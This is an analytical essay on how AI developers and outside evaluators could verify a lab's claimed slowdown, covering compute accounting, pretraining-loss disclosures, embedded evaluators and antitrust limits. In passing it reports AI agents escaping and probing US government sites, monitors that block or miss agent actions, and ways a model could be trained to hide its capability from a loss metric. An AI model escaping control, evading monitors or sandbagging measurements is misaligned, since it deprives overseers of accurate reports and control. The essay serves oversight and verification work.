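Continued buying and a late release fit all four explanations, and so do departures unless a rival knows who left and why. Buying less is also ambiguous, and a rival that read OpenAI's lower compute target as restraint would have been wrong. OpenAI told investors it was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, less than half of its original $1.4 trillion commitment, and Futurism linked the change to investors' unease about spending. In July 2026, Altman said OpenAI had "badly undershot"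 on compute because he "got psyched out by the financial markets", according to *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (Podcast Alpha, 2026).

This evidence mostly rules out failure as the explanation for OpenAI's July pause, because Astra was a strong model and came out within weeks. Concealment is possible but unlikely, because the company had little reason to invent a pause that drew attention to its own security lapse, and many employees would have known if it was false. A compute shortage may also have contributed, since OpenAI was short enough of chips that it had closed its video product, Sora, to free some for coding.

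### Safety reasons that are also convenient

More than one of the four explanations can apply to the same delay. A company may be short of chips and also worried about its next model, and its managers may not know which reason mattered more. A rival needs to know whether either reason alone would have slowed the company and when it will speed up again, but not which one mattered more.

OpenAI gave up less by pausing than a company with plenty of chips would have, because it could use the freed computing power elsewhere. That does not make the danger less real, but if the chip shortage was part of the reason for the pause, the pause would be more likely to end when new chips arrived, whether or not the safeguards were ready. A rival could learn something from the timing, since a training run that stays on hold after a large delivery of chips is better evidence of caution than one that restarts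 the same week.

A company can make a pause easier to check by stating in advance what would end it. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in September it would resume "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards. Outsiders can't check a company's confidence, so OpenAI could declare that condition met whenever it was convenient. They could more easily check a condition that required OpenAI to fix a named flaw and pass an outside test.

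A rule set in advance also helps, because the company adopted it before knowing when it would be useful. OpenAI's safety framework, first published in 2023, required it to slow development if a model might have "critical" hacking ability. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI invoked this requirement when it could not rule out that Astra had such ability. The company still decided for itself whether the model had reached the threshold, and within two weeks it said it was rewriting the framework.

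Safety work can also improve the product. During its April freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of its training environments, including broken tasks that presumably taught its models very little. Fixing them made training safer and probably more effective, so the gains may have made up for the lost month. A developer whose agents keep escaping also has a practical reason to stop and repair its systems, whatever it thinks about the pace of AI. Altman said the break-in had "forced" the pause. OpenAI could have carried on, so the pause still counts as restraint, but a rival would be unwise to expect it to continue once the repairs are done.

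### Strategy, publicity and the reply

Critics suspect self-interest. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, which first appeared in The Conversation, argues that a coordinated slowdown could help the leading companies put off strict laws, and that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep out smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones. The article adds that a slowdown would give the companies time to earn back their spending, and a respectable explanation if their models stopped improving. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly preparing to go public when they disclosed their pauses, and Nolan observed that they seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety.

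People have questioned whether AI companies' stated reasons for delays are sincere since at least 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of possible misuse. Many researchers called that a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but this did not show whether its caution had been sincere.

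Some of the charges are easier to test against events in 2026. The claim about a plateau looks wrong, since OpenAI's next model was on trend and both companies had much stronger unreleased models. The dates only partly support the claim about avoiding laws. TechSpot noted that OpenAI announced its slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. Altman had already mentioned the pause in July, before that threat, so the threat might explain the timing of the August announcement but not the pause itself.

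Anthropic kept its April freeze quiet for more than four months, so publicity is a poor explanation for the freeze itself. It better explains why Anthropic disclosed the freeze in August, shortly after OpenAI had received attention for its own pause. Talking about danger also displeased some Anthropic investors, who wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, although another told Axios that the warnings were credible (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

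The critics have a stronger argument when they point out how little the companies gave up. The July pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI was selling Astra just over two weeks after describing it. Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. Its later pauses went further than that policy required, but they were temporary and covered only part of its training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step and that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

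## Figures a developer can publish about its own pace

OpenAI and Anthropic described their 2026 pauses without giving a baseline, so outsiders could not work out how much research had stopped. A pause would be much easier to judge if the developer published the same figures every few weeks. Since September, both companies have begun to publish numbers on how they use compute or how well their models predict text. A rival will want to know whether it can check such a number and what the developer would lose by publishing a false one. The developer worries that an accurate number might help the rival catch up.

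### Anthropic's three measurements

On 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic published three measurements of its own AI development. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company also published its methods so that other developers could use them. The values below come from IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

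| Measurement | Value | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | 26%, up from less than 1% in February | August 2026 |
| Share of AI agents' actions that a live monitor blocked | 0.002% of more than a billion | August 2026 |
| Share of research and development compute that went to safety research | 6% | 13–20 July 2026 |

For the first measurement, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated that contribution on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is one level below full autonomy and means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it with full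 autonomy.

A rival cannot repeat this exercise without the internal records, and it may not trust Claude to grade its own contribution. 박 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, suggests that checking the result would require a method shared between companies and a judge from outside Anthropic. The index would also miss some slowdowns. For example, if Anthropic made its researchers wait before using a new model, an older model could still lead 26% of the work.

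The second measurement is about control rather than pace. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed actions it should have blocked.

The compute figure is closest to what a rival wants to know, and Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. The company called its 6% estimate for safety work conservative because it excluded work that advances both safety and capability, as well as compute for the classifiers that screen for misuse. It also pointed out that safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the percentage understates the effort. Press reports differed on what another figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 reported it as safety's share of compute within AI-led research, whereas EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) described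 it as AI-led work's share of all research compute.

Even with agreed definitions, safety's share of research compute would be a poor measure of a slowdown. Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute, with 6 for safety and 94 for capabilities. If it halves its capabilities research and uses the freed chips to serve customers, safety's share rises to 6 out of 53, or 11.3%. If it doubles its safety research and cuts nothing, the share also rises to 11.3%, or 12 out of 106. A rival would need the total and the amount that went to capabilities, and Anthropic did not publish either figure.

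### Accounting for every chip

Larsen and Dean proposed a fuller report in November 2026, with four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, when, on what type of chip, and with which model and data. Research jobs also carry links to any agents or further jobs they started.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. It also estimates how much compute sat idle.
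3. It publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

The scheme counts a job as capability work if it makes models any more capable, even if it also makes them safer. In the example, a company that is not slowing down spends 66% of its compute on capabilities, and one that is slowing down spends 20%, a cut of 70%. The 66% appears to consist of 64% for research and 2% for serving customers whose conversations the company later uses in training.

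Larsen and Dean do not think the basic version could verify a slowdown if a company was determined to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a reported cut from 66% to 20% could be a cut to only 26%, which is still a reduction of about 60%. But a reported cut from 66% to 60% could be no cut at all. The scheme is much better suited to verifying a large, lasting shift of compute than a short delay in one training run.

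Larsen and Dean particularly worry about two general ways such a figure can fail. A company may benefit from work on computers that its records do not cover, and it may put capability work under the wrong label. Both can happen without an executive lying. If managers have to meet a target for capabilities compute, staff will tend to give projects that could be classified either way whichever label helps meet it. Larsen and Dean therefore want companies to state explicitly that they are doing neither.

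They would also have each report describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute were mislabelled, the chance that all 30 projects were correctly labelled would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be 55% for one report and 16% over three. A rival's engineers could read the descriptions, but they would have to recognize a mislabelled project from what the company wrote about it.

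A company's total compute is easier to check, because a rival could compare the company's logs with Epoch AI's outside estimate. The rival also needs the total to tell whether a smaller share for capability research means less compute for it. If total compute grew by a factor of 3.3, a company could cut that share from 66% to 20% and still use as much compute on capability research as before. Better methods can also make up for a cut in compute. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure how capable the models are and adjust the required split accordingly.

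The AI Futures Project also proposes a way to avoid most of the labelling. Auditors would check only how much compute the company set aside for safety, and the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that compute. If it used the compute for capability research, it would reveal its discoveries to competitors. Rivals could do much of the checking themselves, although a real advance in safety might also help them build better products.

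The penalty for a false report depends on where the company publishes it. Larsen and Dean suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, which is about what Anthropic spent on compute every 23 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. Larsen and Dean want the report moved as soon as possible into financial disclosures or a regulation with larger penalties. They expect legal liability to make chief executives and boards check the numbers more carefully, though it might not expose employees who were deceiving the board. Investors would still have little reason to sue over secret research that made the company more valuable.

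An allocation report would probably help competitors only modestly, because it would show how a company divides its compute but not how to train a better model. Project descriptions and the evidence behind the totals are more sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on the missing material, but a rival had to take those conclusions on trust.

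### Pretraining loss

Compute allocation shows what a developer puts into its research, while pretraining loss measures part of what comes out. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is:

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

Perplexity is e^loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

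Developers usually keep these figures secret. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), acknowledging that they would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 but did not know what they would be.

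Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross the first limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that Pachocki's essay named no outside verifier.

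If the measure were reliable, rivals could use it to see whether, and how fast, a developer was approaching a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the later rate, a developer would get from 0.76 to Pachocki's window in about five or six months.

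A short delay would be hard to see. Six weeks of progress at the later rate is only 0.018, less than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The chart also plots each model at its release date, so if OpenAI finished a model early and held it back, its progress would look slower. Publishing the date each pretraining run ended would remove that ambiguity, if the rival believed the date.

### Why loss misses much of the progress

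Pretraining loss became attractive partly because it seemed to predict ability well. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well on later tasks, even if they differed in size and amount of training data. But the paper compared pretrained models, and developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning afterwards.

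On 4 December, Kaplan replied to Pachocki and published Anthropic's loss curve, which runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to the company's unreleased models. Kaplan also compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. oaoage gives the values.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
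| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. A rival also cannot infer a released model's loss from its test scores, since models with almost the same loss, such as GPT-4o and o3, can have very different scores.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A rival that judged OpenAI's pace by loss would have wrongly concluded that the company had nearly stopped, because most of its progress was coming from reinforcement learning and reasoning models. A developer could create the same impression today by publishing an accurate, flat loss curve while shifting its effort to later stages of training.

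Kaplan worries that a limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Improving models with more reinforcement learning might therefore be more dangerous than improving them with more pretraining. Besides loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

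A rival can at least check overall capability once the developer releases the model. Before that, the rival depends on published scores, such as those for Anthropic's unreleased models in Kaplan's charts.

### Why one company's loss cannot be compared with another's

Companies divide text into tokens differently. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives the example of GPT-3, which used about 50,000 distinct tokens, and GPT-4, which used about 100,000. The difference matters because developers average loss per token:

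loss per token = loss per character × characters per token

Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a loss of 0.20 per character. A company whose tokens average 4.5 characters would report a loss of 0.90 per token, while one whose tokens average 3.6 characters would report 0.72 and appear close to Pachocki's window, although its model is no better. This could be a problem for Anthropic, which uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, according to Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

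Each company can correct for differences between tokenizers, the programs that divide up text, by dividing its total loss by the length of the text in characters or bytes instead of tokens. OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment would not be difficult. Without it, even a single company's curve may be misleading. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not allow for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

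Differences in the test text are harder to correct. OpenAI measures loss on code from its private codebase that it has kept out of training, and Anthropic uses its own code. One company's code may be more repetitive and therefore easier to predict. Neither company can publish its test without revealing its code and letting others train on it. oaoage reports that for this reason only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. Even the slopes can mislead, because the company with longer tokens will report a larger fall in loss per token for the same improvement. Comparing percentage falls corrects for token length but not for the difference in test data.

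Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared dataset for testing every developer. The dataset would have to stay secret, so the third party would need access to each developer's base models, or each developer would have to receive the text and keep it out of training.

For now, a rival cannot check another company's loss because it does not have the test text, and the models it can buy have already gone through reinforcement learning. A developer would also face few consequences for publishing a false number unless an employee exposed it, because the figures so far have appeared in research posts, not in reports that carry special penalties.

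### Cheating with true numbers

A developer that wanted to appear to have slowed down could also publish an accurate but misleading loss. It would need to make the model worse at predicting the test text without making it less useful, which Kaplan thinks would cost almost nothing. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss on that text is infinite.

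That would fool nobody, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler attempts to hide a model's ability. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and might also train the model briefly to bring out any hidden ability. Some cases would be unclear even to a competent auditor, because a company may have good reasons to change its tokenizer or train its model to do something other than predict the next token. Davidmanheim thinks a pretrained model's perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

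Publishing honest numbers can make it harder to persuade rivals to slow down. OpenAI's curve didn't reveal how to train the model, but it showed competitors that pretraining could still improve quickly after years of slow progress. A company that had concentrated on reinforcement learning might respond by putting more compute into pretraining. But Anthropic published its own curve 12 days after OpenAI did, so disclosure can also encourage rivals to publish their figures.

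### Progress that accumulates unused

A limit on loss would not stop researchers from finding better ways to pretrain models. They could test ideas in small experiments and save them until the limit was lifted. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, meaning progress that a developer has made but is not yet using. Almost every way of slowing down creates some overhang.

| Way to slow | What accumulates | How the developer can use it later |
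|---|---|---|
| Limit pretraining loss | Better training methods | One large run that applies them all |
| Move compute to customers | Chips the company could use for research | Move them back |
| Wait before using new models for AI research | Stronger models than researchers are allowed to use | Give researchers access to them |

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given loss to a third each year. After 18 months at a limit, the company could train as if it had about five times as many chips (3^1.5). The loss it published during that time would have been flat and accurate, but a rival that had slowed down in response could fall behind after a single training run. The methods could also leak before then. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, warned that China could steal them and that this would probably end an American slowdown suddenly.

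Larsen and colleagues support limits on loss despite the risk of an overhang. They think an overhang makes a slowdown harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the extra time gained. They also think developers might lift the limits gradually or not at all. Pachocki's version would create somewhat less overhang because later training could continue. That also makes it a weaker limit, since better reinforcement learning alone might produce an AI researcher more capable than any person. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well as large runs.

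A rival could detect some of the accumulation by reading the two kinds of figure together. Finding better methods takes compute, so a flat loss with capabilities research still using 66% of compute would suggest that the developer was saving up improvements. A flat loss with that share at 20% would be much better evidence of restraint, though the developer could move the chips back to research long before its next report.

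### When competition law limits sharing

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides alone to slow down or to publish its figures has made no agreement. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers voluntary pauses under public pressure fairly safe for this reason. An agreement not to train beyond a common loss limit is riskier, because a court might treat it as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which courts usually condemn without considering the justification.

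Sharing data can create antitrust risk even without a signed agreement. Courts may treat a private exchange of company-specific information about future products as evidence of an agreement. Until 2023, US antitrust agencies offered a safe harbor for some data exchanges in health care, which other industries also used as a guide. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be at least three months old, and each statistic had to combine figures from at least five providers. By contrast, a rival trying to confirm a slowdown needs recent figures for one named company, and preferably its plans.

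Felstead sees the same conflict in agreements to pause generally. Commitments, notifications, verification and penalties make a pause more credible, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Safety might not be a defense. In a case about engineers who had banned competitive bidding, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition would endanger the public. A company that lost an antitrust case over a pause could owe private plaintiffs three times their losses.

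Felstead thinks separate contracts with a common auditor would be easier to defend, although they might still function as a joint restraint if one company's test result obliged the others to stop. Publishing figures is probably safer than exchanging them privately, and it also reaches Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to join a private exchange. But a public promise to stay above a certain loss if competitors do the same could look like an invitation to agree.

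Altman has linked OpenAI's proposal to the White House accord, in which the companies agreed to develop safety standards. The accord is voluntary, so it is unlikely to protect them from antitrust liability as a law would. If Congress required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, complying would not be a conspiracy. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, could take a more modest step by explaining how they would treat coordination on AI safety.

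## Outside evaluators working inside a company

A rival cannot check most of the figures a developer publishes, because it has no access to the job logs, test data and unreleased models behind them. A developer that refuses to show these to a competitor may still show them to an outside evaluator, who works on the company's premises and publishes conclusions. Anthropic and OpenAI began to allow this in autumn 2026.

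The original argument for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies was about safety. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders used to get a model shortly before its release. That was too late to catch problems like those behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It is also too late to check a slowdown, since evaluators cannot tell from a finished model what else its developer was training.

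### Who gets in, and on what terms

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff employee-level access. They can use internal tools and systems about as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, but a rival would want that information to confirm a slowdown.

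OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations a month later.

| Evaluator | Team and period | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access that Amodei pledged would be ongoing | Risks, safety practices and whether Anthropic keeps its commitments |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI could tell |
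| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitors meant to catch it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who study models' internal workings | Problems that develop during training runs |

None of the evaluators at OpenAI has the job of measuring how fast the company is moving. Altman had promised them "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce may publish a list of what it asked for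 and what OpenAI refused.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn work there, and Transluce took none from the company it was assessing, though both accepted free computing. Goodfire's position is less clear. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

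The publication rules would matter most to a rival. OpenAI can ask its assessors to remove confidential information or delay a report, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavorable. Apollo may also explain how redactions affected its conclusions. However, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a supposedly paused training run was continuing, Apollo could not report this on the engineer's word alone, though it could disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

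Transluce faces a tighter limit because it cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models where a company would hide its progress. OpenAI's board safety committee will get Transluce's full report, but competitors will see only the public version.

### The comparison with bank examiners

In the September essay, Amodei promised to embed evaluators and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

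Gyges is right about authority. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners on site at the largest national banks, and a bank cannot remove them because it dislikes their findings. The examiners can inspect any of the bank's records and question its staff under oath, and it is a crime to lie to them or obstruct them. The regulator can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice and remove its executives.

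If Anthropic or OpenAI withdrew access, an evaluator could protest and tell the public. Transluce can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, but no outside authority could order the company to restore access. A rival should treat an unexplained withdrawal as bad news, though it might not hear about one for months. Evaluators could shorten that delay by promising to publish brief statements on fixed dates, because rivals would notice if one were missing.

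Other parts of the comparison favor the AI evaluators. METR publishes its conclusions, whereas bank examiners' reports are confidential and competing banks normally never read them. Bank supervisors also may not use their legal powers. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, found that Fed supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough.

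The banking system also suggests that payment by the company is not necessarily a problem. Banks fund the Comptroller's office through compulsory fees, which they cannot withhold after a bad report. An AI evaluator that takes no fee may still depend on the company, which can refuse to renew the access the evaluator needs.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best example so far of what an evaluator can find out is METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, of how much AI was speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, so most of the work came before Anthropic announced its October arrangement. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. It also saw figures for pretraining,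 reinforcement learning and the training compute each used, as well as test scores for unreleased models, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before that.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before | Range |
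|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's index scores | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same scores, analyzed in other ways | Varies | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times | None reported |

Access to unreleased models affected the answer. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that Anthropic's pace had not changed apart from a single jump when Mythos appeared. A competitor buying access to Anthropic's products would have seen only those public models.

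METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. If the contributions add up, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of twice. Keeping new models out of research could then slow a company considerably, although researchers would still have the older ones. METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

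The assessment also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, its public risk report said that AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was not false, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic's safety policy had a threshold at 2, and readers of the public report could not tell how close the company was to it.

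Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that persuaded METR, to avoid helping other developers. It also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The redactions are more damaging because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outsiders will always have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to read the evidence and interpret it themselves. Cotra works at METR and wrote this six weeks before the assessment came out. Without the evidence, a rival has to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

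Redaction might do less harm to a report on a slowdown. Whether a company started a large pretraining run before a given date is a fairly simple fact, and an evaluator could confirm it without revealing how the company trains its models. Confirming that the company had halved its capabilities compute would again require judgment, because someone has to decide which projects count. Even an insider could not quickly confirm a slowdown from index scores. If Anthropic's pace fell from 1.9 times the old rate to 1.5, a cut of about a fifth, the new pace would still be within METR's confidence interval.

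### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a version of a much older problem in arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to limit weapons, even when both sides would save money, because monitoring that reveals enough to show a state is complying can also help an enemy attack it. They traced this problem in the Cold War, the rivalry between the great powers before the Second World War, and Iraq after 1991. In AI, the equivalent danger is that a competitor will use what it learns to catch up.

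Some level of monitoring satisfies both sides only if the least that would convince the observer reveals no more than the monitored side can afford. A simple version, with invented numbers, shows what this means for AI. Suppose a pretender gains B from secret training if nobody finds out and loses C if somebody does. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of exposure, p, satisfies:

p ≥ B ÷ (B + C)

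If B and C are equal, the rival needs monitoring that has at least a 50% chance of exposing secret training. Suppose also that the developer would give up at most two weeks of its lead to be believed.

| What the monitor sees | Chance of exposing secret training | Lead lost if a rival sees it | Expected loss through an evaluator with a 10% risk of leaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total chip use | 20% | 0.5 weeks | 0.05 weeks |
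| Logs of every job | 60% | 3 weeks | 0.3 weeks |
| Logs, code and training data | 90% | 10 weeks | 1 week |

If the rival sent its own inspectors, no level of access would work. Total chip use would reveal too little, and showing them the job logs would set the developer back three weeks, one more than it can accept. If an outside evaluator saw the logs and passed on only a conclusion, the expected setback would be well under two weeks.

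The rival must also judge whether the evaluator would report what it found. If the rival puts the probability of that at q, its chance of hearing about secret training is p × q. When the evaluator sees only job logs, q must be at least 83% for that chance to reach the required 50%. When it also sees the code and training data, q only has to be 56%. A developer can therefore convince a more distrustful rival by giving the evaluator more access. But this requires the developer to trust the evaluator more, since it would refuse to show the code if it put the risk of a leak above 20%.

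METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole one of its access keys to public AI models. In May, they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but called both incidents near-misses. It also restricts what its own staff can see. Cotra, for example, had not seen the unredacted assessment of Anthropic.

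A rival state may also use an intermediary to spy. The Washington Post reported in 1999 that American intelligence services had used UN inspection teams in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the inspection agency's knowledge. An AI developer might worry that spies would use its evaluator in the same way, particularly if the evaluator works inside several leading companies.

An evaluator's published conclusion can help rivals even if the evaluator leaks nothing else. Any developer could learn from METR's report that using AI for research was helping Anthropic and had not yet reached an obvious limit, which is a reason to do more of it.

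### Why a competitor might believe the evaluator

A competitor would first look at the evaluator's ties to the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods, but such rules address financial and employment ties more easily than friendships.

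METR also has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, because an evaluator that antagonized all of them would have nothing left to evaluate. METR may therefore soften its language without being asked.

METR's record of public disagreement is some evidence against this. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. When Anthropic planned changes, METR published an updated review alongside the original. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

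A rival should give more weight to findings that could hurt Anthropic than to those that could not. The threshold finding could hurt the company, because it suggests that Anthropic should have acted sooner. The finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled is weaker evidence of METR's independence, since some investors would have welcomed it two weeks before the company's shares began trading. METR has not yet had to contradict Anthropic about a slowdown, which would test that independence much more severely.

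The number of evaluators also matters. Suppose the rival thinks there is only a 50% chance that METR would report what it finds, and a 60% chance that the job logs would expose secret training. The rival would then have a 30% chance of hearing about the training. A second evaluator with the same access and credibility would raise this to 51%, just enough in the example above, if the two were independent. The expected loss from leaks would rise too, but only to about 0.6 weeks.

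The four outside organizations in OpenAI's program mostly study different things, so they do not check one another's work. Apollo, for example, might not notice a mistake in METR's work on the largest reinforcement learning run. Several also come from the same small community of AI safety researchers, so they may share assumptions or trust the same people. A competitor would have more reason to believe two evaluators' reports if it had chosen one of the evaluators itself, as each party to a commercial arbitration often chooses an arbitrator.

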